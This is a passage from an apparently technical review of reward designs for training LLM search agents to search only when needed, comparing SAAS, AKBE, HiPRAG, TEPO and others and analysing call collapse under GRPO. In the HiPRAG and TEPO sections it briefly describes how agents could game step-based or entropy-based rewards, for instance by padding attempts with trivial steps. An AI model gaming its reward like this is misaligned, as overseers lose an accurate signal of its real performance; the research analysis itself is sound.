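| No search needed | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Search needed, *N*min = 2 | | | 1 | 0.95 |
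| Undetermined | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the four search-free attempts at the fragrance question all answer Houston. With the search engine on, one attempt is right after two searches, one is right after three, and two are wrong. The question therefore needs a search, *N*min is 2, and the two right attempts earn 1 and 0.95. GRPO turns these rewards into scores of +1.05 and +0.95, so the third search, an extra check on McComb, hardly matters. Once every attempt is right, only the search penalty separates the rewards, and GRPO's rescaling cancels its size, so even a 0.05 difference has a large effect on the scores. The penalty is therefore weak while the agent is still learning to answer a question and strong after it has mastered it. Tang and colleagues also switch the penalty on only when accuracy has stopped improving, because a flat penalty had made an earlier run collapse.

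Requiring two right attempts out of four protects against lucky recall. If a model has a one in ten chance of recalling an answer, it will get at least two of four attempts right only 5% of the time, but at least one of eight right 57% of the time. The requirement protects less well against lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers, such as which of two court cases came first. A model that guesses at random will get at least two of four right 69% of the time, and SAAS will charge for every search on that question.

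A "no search needed" label also doesn't mean the model can answer reliably from memory. A question it gets right from memory 70% of the time will receive the label 92% of the time. The label penalizes each search by 0.05 rather than forbidding it, so a search still raises the expected reward if it lifts the chance of a right answer from 70% to at least 74%.

### What SAAS saved, and where it lost

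Tang and colleagues trained their agents on questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA and had GPT-4 judge the answers. The table gives accuracy, with searches per question in brackets. The averages are over seven test sets. The outcome-only agent is their own, trained with GRPO and no penalty.

| Method | 3B, average | 3B, Natural Questions | 7B, average | 7B, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
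| SAAS | 45.8% (1.13) | 43.6% (0.72) | 48.7% (0.97) | 47.8% (0.74) |
| HiPRAG | 43.6% (1.89) | 52.5% (1.39) | 49.8% (2.19) | 56.0% (1.96) |
| Outcome reward only | 46.5% (2.26) | 46.4% (1.86) | 50.2% (2.94) | 48.3% (2.32) |

At 3 billion parameters, SAAS was more accurate than HiPRAG on average and made 40% fewer searches. At 7 billion, it was 1.1 points less accurate on average and made 56% fewer searches. On Natural Questions, however, HiPRAG was more accurate by 8.9 points at the smaller size and 8.2 points at the larger.

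Skipped searches explain only a small part of that gap. The outcome-only agent searched more than HiPRAG on Natural Questions and still scored 6.1 and 7.7 points lower, so HiPRAG's advantage there didn't come simply from searching more. SAAS scored 2.8 points lower than the outcome-only agent at 3 billion parameters and 0.5 lower at 7 billion, which is a better estimate of how much searching less lowered scores on this test set.

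Tang and colleagues describe SAAS as reducing over-search without compromising accuracy. Compared with the outcome-only agents, it made between 43% and 67% fewer searches, while average accuracy fell by 0.7 points at 3 billion parameters, 1.5 at 7 billion and 0.8 for a newer model with 4 billion. On TriviaQA, the 7-billion-parameter agent cut its searches from 2.26 to 0.56 without losing accuracy. It lost accuracy mostly on multi-hop questions. On HotpotQA, its searches fell from 3.02 to 0.96 and its accuracy from 57.6% to 53.6%, so each of the two extra searches had added about two points. Dropping them makes sense if the penalty per search is 0.05 of the value of a right answer, but not if a right answer is worth more than 50 searches. Even after this training, the agent searched on 45.9% of the questions that it could answer unaided.

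### Why the knowledge boundary moves

SAAS repeats its test of whether a question needs a search because the result can change during training. In the run that Tang and colleagues tracked, the share of questions answerable without searching rose from 12.7% to 24.3%. Labels kept from the start of the run would therefore reward some searches that were no longer needed.

Part of the rise probably comes from better recall of facts the model already had. Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning without a search engine. Its average score rose from 48% to 61% on the easy questions, but only from 5% to 7% on the hard ones. So training helped the model retrieve and express facts it partly knew, but taught it few new ones. Training with a search engine could also add facts. Search-R1 and its descendants exclude retrieved passages from the training update, but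 the agent often repeats the useful parts in its own reasoning, which the update includes. No one has separated the effect of better recall from that of newly learned facts in these experiments.

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring the change by classifying every question once, with the untrained model, and keeping the labels fixed. At 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 45.8% to 42.8%, and the average number of searches fell from 1.13 to 1.07. The drop in accuracy fits their argument, but the drop in searches is odd. An untrained model knows less, so its labels should mark more questions as needing a search and make the agent search more. Perhaps the estimate of *N*min explains the drop. An untrained model is bad at using a search engine, and its few correct attempts may be lucky ones with few searches, which would set the allowance too low.

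The size of the loss is also uncertain. Changing the number of right attempts needed for the "no search needed" label from two to one, three or four also lowered the score by 2.1 to 2.8 points, with little change in the number of searches. These scores come from the same seven test sets as the main results. If Tang and colleagues chose two because it scored best on those sets, the full method has a small built-in advantage over every variant, including the one with frozen labels.

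### Copying the best attempt

A reward can favour a search-free answer only if some attempt gives one. By the time outcome-only agents search on every question, none of their attempts may do so. Chen and colleagues get round this by leaving the reward alone and adding a second training signal. Their method, AKBE, makes 16 attempts at each question with the search engine and 8 without, and then picks one attempt for the model to imitate:

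| With search | Without search | Attempt to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | Never right | The right attempt with the fewest searches |
| Right at least once | Right at least once | A right attempt without search |
| Never right | Right at least once | A right attempt without search |
| Never right | Never right | None |

The third row covers questions where searching made the answer worse. One question required comparing when Maurice Pialat and Arline Burks Gant died. The search engine returned passages about Barbara Stoddard Burks, and the model concluded that she might be Gant and answered incorrectly. Without the search engine, it recalled both death dates and answered correctly.

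The training objective adds the imitation term to the usual GRPO loss with a weight of 0.05, about one sixteenth, so that the single chosen attempt doesn't outweigh the 16 others. Accuracy fell sharply at weights above 0.2. The table gives exact-match scores for the 4-billion-parameter model, with searches per question in brackets. Here Search-R1 is the same training without the imitation term.

| Method | Multi-hop test sets | Single-step test sets |
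|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 45.4% (3.16) | 55.0% (1.41) |
| OTC-PO | 41.3% (2.06) | 54.9% (1.02) |
| AKBE, frozen boundary | 45.8% (2.45) | 55.1% (1.22) |
| AKBE | 46.8% (2.60) | 55.9% (1.16) |

Chen and colleagues report an average gain of 1.85 points over the seven test sets. The largest gain was 4.8 points, or six questions, on Bamboogle. Without Bamboogle the average gain is 1.4 points, which is still better than a small loss. The 7-billion-parameter model also improved, scoring 2.1 points higher on the multi-hop sets with 22% fewer searches. OTC-PO's results are better evidence than Fang and Sun had that penalizing searches equally on every question lowers accuracy. OTC-PO made the fewest searches and lost four points on multi-hop questions, but almost none on single-step ones.

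The frozen version takes its labels from a model that has already finished ordinary GRPO training, the opposite of Tang and colleagues' experiment. That model knows more than the learner does, so its labels train the learner to skip searches it still needs. The frozen version made fewer searches than AKBE on the multi-hop sets and scored one point lower.

Chen and colleagues removed one kind of example at a time to see which ones mattered. Without the examples of necessary searches, multi-hop accuracy fell to 43.6%, below plain Search-R1, because all the remaining examples taught the model not to search. IKEA lost accuracy in the same way when it was trained only on easy questions. Removing either of the other two kinds lowered accuracy by less than half a point. Chen and colleagues also tried training the model both towards the best attempt and away from the one with the most searches. That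 version did well at first, then collapsed after step 150.

AKBE counts a question as known if at least one of eight search-free attempts is right, which seems too generous. Chen and colleagues found that, on average, about five of the eight attempts at these questions were right, but between 17% and 18% of the questions had only one right attempt. Some of those single successes must be luck. The low weight on the imitation term limits the harm, because the ordinary reward still favours a search that turns wrong answers into right ones.

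Even with the additional attempts, training steps took 15% less time on average with AKBE than without it. Search-free attempts are short and don't wait for a search engine, and the attempts with search get shorter as the agent learns to make fewer calls.

### When the search engine may not help

The model can't answer some questions even with a search. SAAS doesn't penalize searches on such questions, and AKBE gives the model no example to imitate for them. *ToolVision* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, applies a similar filter. It gives extra weight to questions that the model answers correctly with tools but rarely without them, and excludes hard questions on which tools bring no clear benefit.

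*KbSD* (Feng, Jiang and Wu, 2026) adds the quality of the search results as a second test. It counts a question as known if at least 60% of attempts without search are right, and separately scores whether the retrieved passages support an answer. The agent should combine memory and search results if both are good, rely on the good one if only one is, and decline to answer if neither is. During training, a copy of the model is given these labels and the right answer and writes a demonstration, which the model learns to reproduce without being given either.

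The agent sometimes searched even when it knew which source to trust. One question mentions a depot ship "operated by the Royal Australian Navy (RAN)" and asks which organisation the submarine HMAS AE1 belonged to. The trained agent searched ten times before correctly answering "the Royal Australian Navy".

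## Can each decision to search be rewarded separately?

SAAS and AKBE test whether the model can answer a whole question without searching. A multi-hop question often mixes facts the model knows with facts it doesn't, so a single label for the question doesn't show which searches were wasted. In the fragrance example, the model has to look up the singer but may already know where she was born. HiPRAG, which Wu and colleagues built for this problem, checks every step of an attempt and includes the result in the reward.

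### Splitting an attempt into steps

A Search-R1 agent alternates blocks of reasoning with queries. One block often contains both the conclusion from the last search and the plan for the next, and any facts the agent recalls are mixed into the text. A simple program can't separate these decisions, and having a strong model do it for every attempt would slow training. HiPRAG therefore has the agent write its attempt as a series of marked steps. Each step starts with reasoning and ends with a conclusion, and in between the agent may send a query and read the results. The prompt shows examples of this format, and the agent is rewarded for following it. After training, 96.3% of test attempts followed the format.

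Wu and colleagues illustrate the layout with a question about the company that makes the graphics chip in the latest PlayStation. It asks who runs the company and what its share price was at the last close. The agent takes four steps:

1. It searches for the latest console and concludes that it is the PlayStation 5.
2. Without searching, it concludes that AMD makes the chip.
3. It searches for AMD's chief executive and finds Lisa Su.
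4. It searches for the share price.

HiPRAG checks steps 1, 3 and 4 for over-searching because they contain searches. It flags a search if the model's answer to the query without searching matches the step's conclusion. It checks step 2, which has no search, for under-searching, and flags it if it contains a false claim or faulty logic. GPT-4.1 mini judges the first check and GPT-5 mini the second. If the model can name Lisa Su without searching but can't answer its other queries, step 3 is an over-search and the other three steps are good.

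### One bad step out of four

The reward for the attempt is

$$R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4\,A\,F\,\frac{\text{good steps}}{\text{all steps}}$$

where *A* is 1 if the final answer is right and *F* is 1 if the attempt follows the layout, and each is 0 otherwise. The PlayStation attempt earns 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.4 × 3/4 = 1.3. With no bad steps it would earn 1.4, and with four bad steps 1.0. A wrong answer in the right layout earns 0.2, however sensible its searches were.

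Unlike a call penalty, this reward does not penalize a search that the model needed. But because it depends on the share of steps that are good, a bad step lowers it more in a short attempt than in a long one. One bad step lowers the reward by 0.4 in an attempt of one step, 0.1 in an attempt of four, and 0.04 in an attempt of ten. An agent could also raise its reward by adding safe steps. Four more steps that state something obviously true would bring the PlayStation attempt to seven good steps out of eight and its reward to 1.35.

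The bonus also makes answering from memory the better choice when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right, compared with about 87% under OTC-PO and IKEA. The 75% figure assumes a question that needs only one step, a search that always finds the answer, and a check that always catches a search for something the model knew. If *p* is the model's chance of being right from memory, answering unaided earns 0.2 + 1.2*p* on average and searching earns 1.4 − 0.4*p*, and the two are equal at *p* = 0.75.

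HiPRAG's agents still search about once on every single-step question, probably because the check misses many unnecessary searches. In a 3-billion-parameter agent trained without the bonus, the check flagged 13.5% of searches on TriviaQA as unnecessary, although Jin and colleagues' model of the same size answered 45.5% of TriviaQA questions without a search engine. If the check catches three in ten unnecessary searches, the break-even point rises from 75% to 91%.

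So HiPRAG judges each decision separately but rewards the attempt as a whole. If the attempt does well, the unnecessary search for AMD's chief executive is rewarded too. The agent can learn that this search was a mistake only by comparison with other attempts that skipped it.

### Results against the same training without the bonus

Wu and colleagues trained six pairs of agents that differed only in whether the reward included the bonus for good steps. They counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, which is more lenient than requiring an exact match. Each cell gives the rate of right answers without the bonus, then with it, averaged over the seven test sets.

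| Model and algorithm | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 3B, PPO | 56.4 → 64.8% | 7.3 → 6.0% | 57.6 → 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, PPO | 59.3 → 64.1% | 6.1 → 4.9% | 47.5 → 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, GRPO | 58.5 → 64.4% | 8.4 → 4.1% | 52.1 → 33.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B, not instruction-tuned, PPO | 60.3 → 65.4% | 3.8 → 3.2% | 44.0 → 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, PPO | 53.3 → 64.5% | 7.6 → 6.2% | 33.9 → 29.0% |
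| Qwen2.5, 7B, GRPO | 61.2 → 67.2% | 5.2 → 2.3% | 43.3 → 32.6% |

Accuracy rose and both error rates fell in every pair. The largest gain, 11.2 points, is suspect because the 7-billion-parameter baseline under PPO scored lower than the 3-billion-parameter one, so its training probably went badly. The other gains are between 4.8 and 8.4 points. The new layout explains little of the gains. When Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent with Search-R1's reward and HiPRAG's layout, it scored 61.2%, compared with 60.3% for Search-R1 itself.

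Tang and colleagues found no such gain in their reruns, where outcome-only agents were more accurate than HiPRAG agents at both sizes. The two groups agree that HiPRAG agents search less than outcome-only agents, but disagree on whether they answer better.

Wu and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter PPO agent averaged 1.75 searches per question, 29% fewer than the 2.45 for Search-R1 trained on the same model with the same algorithm. They also report a 19% cut relative to β-GRPO, their earlier method that rewards confident queries, but β-GRPO's seven figures average 1.95, not the 2.15 they print, so the cut is about 10%. The agent searched less because it made fewer repeat searches on easy questions (from 1.55 to 1.01 searches per question on Natural Questions) and shorter chains of searches on hard ones (from 3.39 to 2.55 on MuSiQue).

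The HiPRAG paper gives an example in which a shorter chain leads to a better answer. The question asks for the birthplace of the performer of "Slow Down", and specifies in brackets that it means the Lacy J. Dalton song. The baseline agent ignored the brackets, found three artists with songs of that name, looked up where each was born and answered wrongly. The HiPRAG agent identified Dalton without searching and made one search for her birthplace. However, the baseline's first mistake was misreading the question, which led to the extra searches.

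### Penalising one mistake at a time

If penalizing searches reduces over-search but increases under-search, a reward that punishes only one of them should make the other worse. Wu and colleagues tested this on the 3-billion-parameter PPO agent by leaving one type of step out of the bonus. The "over-search only" bonus depends on the share of searches that were needed and ignores steps without a search. The "under-search only" bonus depends on the share of steps without a search that were correct. An attempt with no steps of the relevant type gets the average bonus of its training batch.

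| Bonus | Accuracy | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| Over-search only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| Under-search only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |
| Both | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |

As the tradeoff predicts, penalising only one error reduced it and increased the other. Penalising only over-search reduced over-search by 1.2 points, but raised under-search by 5.2 points and lowered accuracy by half a point. Penalising only under-search reduced under-search by 30.6 points and raised accuracy by 4 points, while over-search rose by half a point. Wu and colleagues conclude that preventing false statements matters more than preventing wasted searches, and the under-search penalty alone did produce 4 of the 4.8 points of accuracy gained with the full bonus.

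The way the two partial rewards handle missing steps may explain some of this. Under the over-search-only reward, an agent that never searches still gets the average bonus, while an agent that makes one unnecessary search gets none, so not searching is the safe choice. Under the under-search-only reward, the agent can search as often as it likes, and one correct unaided step, however trivial, gets the full bonus. The drop in the under-search rate from 47.5% to 16.9% could therefore come partly from searching more and partly from claiming only what is easy to get right, and the rate alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

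The case for penalising both mistakes is weaker than it looks in the table. Adding the over-search check to the under-search check lowered over-search by 1.7 points, raised under-search by 21.2 points and raised accuracy by 0.8 points. But the published average accuracy gives more weight to the larger test sets. If all seven count equally, the agent with only the under-search check is ahead by 0.8 points. It did better on four of the seven, including MuSiQue (28.4% against 26.0%), where the questions need the most searching. Its 8-point lead on Bamboogle amounts to only ten questions.

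The over-search-only agent and the full agent also have identical over-search rates, to one decimal place, on all seven test sets. Two separately trained agents would hardly ever match so closely, so one row of the data is probably a mistaken copy of the other. If the over-search-only agent's row is the copy, its real over-search rates are unknown.

Finally, the over-search check left little to penalise, since it measured an over-search rate of only 6.1% in the agent without any bonus. If the check misses most unnecessary searches, as Tang and colleagues' much higher rates suggest, the experiment compares a strong penalty for under-search with a weak one for over-search. A stricter check might save more searches, but it might also raise under-search by more than 5 points.

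### When the bonus is too large

Wu and colleagues also varied the weight of the bonus, which is 0.4 in the formula above. At 0.2, the agent behaved much like one with no bonus, with 59.6% accuracy and 44.5% under-search. At 0.6, its accuracy was 62.5%, below the 64.1% at 0.4, and neither error rate improved. They explain that with a large bonus, the rewards for right answers differ mostly by how clean the steps were, so the agent shifts to short, cautious plans and stops adding the extra step that might have fixed a doubtful answer.

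A failed attempt earns 0.2 and the lowest-scoring right answer earns 1.0, a gap of 0.8 regardless of the bonus. The best right answer earns 0.4 more than the lowest-scoring one at the usual bonus weight and 0.6 more at the higher weight, which is close to the 0.8 gained by being right. The size of the bonus matters in these runs because PPO, unlike GRPO, does not rescale rewards within each question.

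Raising the weight of the layout reward from 0.2 to 0.6 did similar harm, lowering accuracy from 64.1% to 61.2%. At the higher weight, an agent can get 0.6 for a single guess in the correct layout, and getting the answer right adds only 0.4 plus the bonus.

### What the judges cost and how often they are wrong

The checks took 42 of the 325 seconds in a training step for the 3-billion-parameter model, or 13%, while generating the attempts took 64%. The checks are fast because the model answers the bare queries in batches while the outside judges work in parallel. These figures don't include the fees for the two commercial judges.

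Wu and colleagues then replaced both judges with open models, trying one pair with 30 billion parameters and another with 4 billion. They compared each pair's judgments with human labels on 200 attempts and used each pair to train a new agent.

| Judges | Agreement on over-search | Agreement on under-search | Agent's accuracy | Agent's under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini | 98.3% | 95.6% | 64.1% | 38.1% |
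| Open, 30 billion parameters | 97.5% | 94.5% | 64.0% | 39.2% |
| Open, 4 billion parameters | 96.5% | 92.5% | 63.4% | 42.4% |

The over-search rate stayed between 4.8% and 4.9% throughout. Comparing two short answers is easy, and a mistake there rarely changes the information the agent has. Checking an unaided claim is harder, and a weak judge that accepts false claims trains the agent to stop searching too early. The smallest judges lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points, which makes the method fairly easy to reproduce, but that drop is nearly as large as the 0.8-point gap between the full bonus and the under-search-only bonus.

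### Using the model's own uncertainty

A judge may be unnecessary if the model's own probabilities show whether a search helped. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TEPO, a method that bases a reward on this idea. A language model picks each token from a probability distribution, and entropy measures how spread out that distribution is. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. TEPO averages the entropy over the reasoning just before a tool call and again over the reasoning just after it. A drop suggests that the result made the model more certain.

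They first checked whether the signal tracks usefulness. GPT-4o-mini labelled each call of two 8-billion-parameter models as useful or not. On average, entropy fell after useful calls, by about 0.024 in both models, and rose after useless ones, by 0.019 and 0.011. The pattern was less clear for search. When the Llama model answered multi-hop questions, entropy rose slightly even after useful searches, though much less than after useless ones.

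TEPO's sparse version multiplies the word overlap between the answer and the reference by the share of calls that lowered entropy. A perfect answer gets 0.75 if three of four calls lowered entropy, and 1 if there were no calls. It gets 0 if the only call raised entropy, which is a far harsher penalty than HiPRAG's. The dense version, unlike HiPRAG, rewards each decision separately. Each call gets its own reward, which is higher if the call lowered entropy and is applied to the reasoning that led to the call.

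The table compares both versions with plain GRPO after the same preliminary training. The three multi-hop test sets are HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue. The two mathematics sets are the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests, on which the agents can run code. The number of calls is averaged over all five sets.

| Model and reward | Multi-hop questions | Mathematics | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
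| Qwen2.5, 7B, GRPO | 50.4% | 21.7% | 1.97 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, sparse TEPO | 49.2% | 20.7% | 1.64 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B, dense TEPO | 50.4% | 30.3% | 3.99 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B, GRPO | 52.4% | 12.3% | 2.02 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B, sparse TEPO | 50.5% | 15.3% | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.1, 8B, dense TEPO | 53.2% | 17.7% | 3.60 |

Li and colleagues report that the sparse version cuts calls by 72% relative to the average baseline, but they divided the saving by TEPO's own count. Measured the usual way, as a share of the baselines' count, the saving is 35% for Qwen and 48% for Llama. Against plain GRPO, it is 17% and 18%. In exchange for making fewer calls, the sparse version lost one to two points of accuracy on search questions.

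Dense TEPO's gains were mostly in mathematics. With Qwen, the two versions of TEPO scored 38.8% and 38.7% by exact match on the three sets of search questions, but the dense version made 5.77 calls per question against 2.24. Rewarding each call that left the model more certain, without penalizing calls, made the model search much more without improving its accuracy.

The signal also changes once the agent trains on it. Before this training, on GAIA and two other sets of hard search tasks, entropy fell by an average of 0.003 after useless calls and 0.025 after useful ones. After sparse training, it fell by 0.041 after useless calls and 0.067 after useful ones. The gap is about as wide as before, but the reward depends only on whether entropy fell, and entropy now falls after most calls of either kind. The share of useful calls rose only from 14.0% to 16.4%. Li and colleagues take the larger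 falls as evidence that the method works, but it seems more likely that the agent learned to write with more certainty after reading any result.

A drop in entropy also can't show that a search was unnecessary. In the fragrance example, checking McComb, Mississippi, would probably make the agent more certain of its answer, so the check would count as a good call. An agent could make ten such searches where one would do and lose no reward. Ye and colleagues similarly criticize TEPO for having no reference for how many calls a task needs.

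### Training a model to score each call

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, train a separate 3-billion-parameter model to score each search call. To create the training data, DeepSeek-R1 answered questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA with a search engine, then labelled whether each of its own calls was necessary and whether the query was well written. A call scores 1 only if it passes both tests. The small model learned to predict this score from 10,000 labelled attempts. During training, the search agent receives a small reward after each call and the usual outcome reward at the end of the attempt, so a good search can earn credit even if the final answer is wrong.

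Adding the scores to Search-R1 training raised average accuracy by 1.2 to 2.2 points in four comparisons, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters under PPO and GRPO. Wu and colleagues report larger gains, although the two papers count right answers differently. The scores made a training step take 8.8% longer.

Neither criterion raised accuracy by itself, unlike HiPRAG's under-search check. A 3-billion-parameter PPO agent scored 32.8% without the call scores and 34.9% with both criteria. With only the criterion for good queries, it scored 31.1% and made almost exactly four calls on every test set, easy or hard, because every well-written query added to its reward. With only the criterion for necessary calls, it averaged 2.82 calls and scored 32.3%. The call scores also needed a small weight. At the best weight, 0.05, four perfect calls add 0.2 to the reward of 1 for a right answer. At 0.3,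 they add 1.2, more than the right answer does, and accuracy fell to 30.6%.

Under GRPO, how much the agent searched depended on which calls' scores were compared. Later calls in an attempt tend to score lower because they build on earlier mistakes. When Ma and colleagues compared all the calls in a group, late calls usually scored below average and the agent learned to make fewer calls. Comparing first calls only with first calls, second calls with second calls, and so on raised accuracy from 41.2% to 42.5%. An agent trained this way has little reason to search less, and Ma and colleagues claim only that it doesn't make many more calls than one trained with outcome reward alone.

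Individual attempts can still get shorter. For example, one question was whether Arnold Palmer Regional Airport and Luis Muñoz Marín International Airport are in the same country. The agent without call scores found that one is in Pennsylvania and the other in Puerto Rico, searched twice more on whether Puerto Rico and the United States are the same country, and answered "Tasman Sea". The agent with call scores stopped after the first two searches and answered yes, using its existing knowledge that Puerto Rico is a US territory.

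Human annotators agreed with 89% of the necessity labels, but a search counts as "necessary" if the task requires the fact, even if the agent already knows it. A worked example in the instructions to DeepSeek-R1 labels a search for the capital of France as necessary. That search would get the same score from a 3-billion-parameter agent as from a far larger one, and the score wouldn't change as the agent learned more. HiPRAG's over-search check instead asks the agent itself the query during training, so the result can change as the agent's knowledge does.

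## Why do some penalised agents stop searching altogether?

Most of the penalised agents in the earlier experiments settled at about one search per question, but a few kept searching less. In call collapse, the agent stops searching altogether, even on questions it can't answer from memory, and more training doesn't bring the searches back.

### Agents that gave up searching

Before designing SAAS, Tang and colleagues first tried the same search penalty on every question. They describe a steep fall in searches rather than a complete stop. Accuracy was lower than with an outcome reward, and training broke down at around step 250. They blame the penalty for discouraging searches that the agent needed.

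Ye and colleagues saw a clearer case when they reran OTC-PO, whose reward for a right answer shrinks with each search. After step 300, their 27-billion-parameter model fell to about one call per hundred attempts. When they trained it for 1,000 steps instead of 500, it again stopped making calls, and its success rate in training also fell. The models with 4 and 9 billion parameters did not collapse.

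Ye and colleagues tested the 27-billion-parameter OTC-PO model at an earlier point in training to avoid judging the method by a collapsed agent. On GAIA, it solved 52.1% of tasks, slightly more than the untrained model, with about half as many calls. But on Bamboogle's two-step questions, it made only 0.42 calls per question and got 45.6% right, while their own CARE-PO agent got 72.0%. So it was already searching too little on short questions before it stopped making calls.

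Both reports come from researchers presenting a competing method, and Ye and colleagues had to rebuild OTC-PO from its published description. They also trained the largest model at a learning rate two thirds higher than the one they used for the smaller models, which may be why only that model collapsed. The higher rate can't be the whole explanation, because a model of the same size trained with CARE-PO at that rate kept making calls.

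Agents can also stop searching when the penalty depends on how useful each search is, rather than on the number of searches. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores each search by how much its results raise the model's probability of giving the right answer, compared with passages fetched for other questions. Penalising low-scoring searches at full strength could teach the model never to search, since that avoids the penalty. *IG-Search* therefore multiplies those penalties by 0.1, which worked better than removing them.

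A small penalty can also produce a milder version of the problem. *ProMMSearchAgent* (2026), which covers agents that search for text and images, tested taking a tenth off the outcome reward if the agent had used any tool. The resulting "tool-shy" agent searched too little on questions that depended on outside knowledge.

### How a group runs out of attempts to compare

With an outcome reward, a question that every attempt gets right has no effect on GRPO training. A penalty per search changes this, because right answers that used different numbers of searches now get different rewards. The table shows OTC-PO's rewards, with a cap of four searches, for groups of four attempts.

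| Group | Searches | Rewards | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question, all right | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1, 0.87, 0.87, 0.71 | +1.35, +0.06, +0.06, −1.47 |
| Easy question, all right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 0.87 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| Easy question, all right | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hard question, all wrong | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Hard question, only the search right | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |

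On the easy question, the attempt without a search scores best, so training makes search-free attempts more common. Soon three attempts in four skip the search, and the fourth gets a strongly negative score for searching. Once no attempt searches, every score is zero.

This would be harmless if the model learned to skip the search only on questions it could already answer. But most of the agents in the earlier experiments were poor at recognising those questions, so they learn to skip it on hard questions too. If all four attempts at a hard question skip the search, they all fail and earn 0, and the group contains no evidence that a search would have helped.

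One successful search would restore the signal, as the last row shows, but an agent that has nearly stopped searching is unlikely to make one. At 0.01 calls per attempt, at most one attempt in a hundred makes a call. Even if half of those attempts led to a right answer, only about 4% of groups of eight would contain a successful search. The training tasks that Ye and colleagues selected for CARE-PO needed an estimated three to five calls each, so the real chance would be even lower.

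The table also shows why a small penalty can outweigh a large benefit. The unnecessary search on the easy question lowered the reward by 0.13 and scored −1.73, while the search that led to a correct answer on the hard question raised the reward by 1 and scored +1.73. The scores are the same size because GRPO rescales both groups. Suppose that the model can't distinguish easy questions from hard ones, that it searches in one of every four attempts, and that a search on a hard question works half the time. The two pressures cancel when a third of the questions are easy. If more than a third are easy, training pushes the agent to stop searching altogether.

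The share of easy questions also grows during training, and in the run that Tang and colleagues tracked it nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300. An agent could therefore search normally for hundreds of steps and stop once easy questions became common enough, which would fit the late start of both collapses. This explanation fits Ye and colleagues' case less well if OTC-PO was trained on the same tasks as CARE-PO, because they chose tasks that required at least two retrieved facts.

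Agents that watch video fail in a similar way. In *Look Closer, Look Back, or Wait for Agentic Streaming Video Understanding*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about a live stream. It could answer at once from four recent frames, or first zoom in, look up earlier footage or wait for more. A few coarse frames were often enough to guess a multiple-choice answer. When tool use was penalised, direct guesses therefore earned more than the average for their group of sampled attempts, and GRPO suppressed tool use.

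### Collapse without a penalty

Training with GRPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to search penalties. In *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models with between 0.5 and 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems, without tools, and gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In between 28% and 45% of groups, the attempts were all right or all wrong, so they all earned the same reward and produced no training signal. Across 245 training setups, the share of such groups in the first 100 steps explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy.

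GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. A penalty per search makes such ties rarer at first, because correct answers that took different numbers of searches now earn different rewards. The ties return when equally correct attempts also search equally often, and they are hard to escape when none of the attempts search.

He and colleagues add invented rewards to a uniform group when computing its mean and standard deviation. This cut the share of uniform groups by about 60% and raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points, but it probably wouldn't fix call collapse. If four search-free attempts are all right, one invented reward of 0.5 gives each of them a score of +0.5, which reinforces not searching. If all four are wrong, an invented reward of 0.1 gives each −0.5, which makes the wrong guesses less likely but doesn't show the model that it should have searched.

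In *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained search agents with an outcome reward and no penalty. They used GRPO on four versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and all four collapsed within 300 steps, with the reward dropping to zero.

They trace the failure to a fall in the probability that the model gives to correct answers. Wrong attempts often begin with a good query. By step 140, the first search in about 60% of wrong attempts returned the same documents as in a correct attempt. When training makes the wrong attempts less likely, it also makes that shared query less likely. The model becomes less sure of everything it writes, the updates grow larger, and the model eventually produces random text.

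Meanwhile, the number of valid searches stayed nearly constant, so the failure Deng and colleagues describe differs from call collapse. The order of events in a failing run should help to tell the two apart, because in their failure the model's certainty falls while it is still searching, whereas in call collapse the searches stop first.

The two may still overlap. Tang and colleagues' penalised run broke down at step 250, within the period when all four of Deng and colleagues' unpenalised agents failed. Tang and colleagues' outcome-only run did better, so the penalty probably caused the breakdown, but a single pair of runs can't rule out chance.

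A penalty might even delay the failure that Deng and colleagues describe. They found that each additional round of search results lowered the probability the model gave to the text it wrote next, and an agent that searches less has fewer such rounds. This could explain why the OTC-PO reward postponed the early collapse that Wang and colleagues saw in ordinary GRPO training.

Deng and colleagues prevent the failure by adding a term to the training objective that resists any drop in the probability of attempts that score zero or more. With this term, the 7-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning scored 48.0% on the seven usual test sets, up from the baseline's 35.0%. The comparison favours the baseline, whose score comes from its best point before the collapse.

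### Learning to search before paying for it

An untrained model searches badly, so a penalty applied from the first training step teaches it to stop searching before it has learned to search well.

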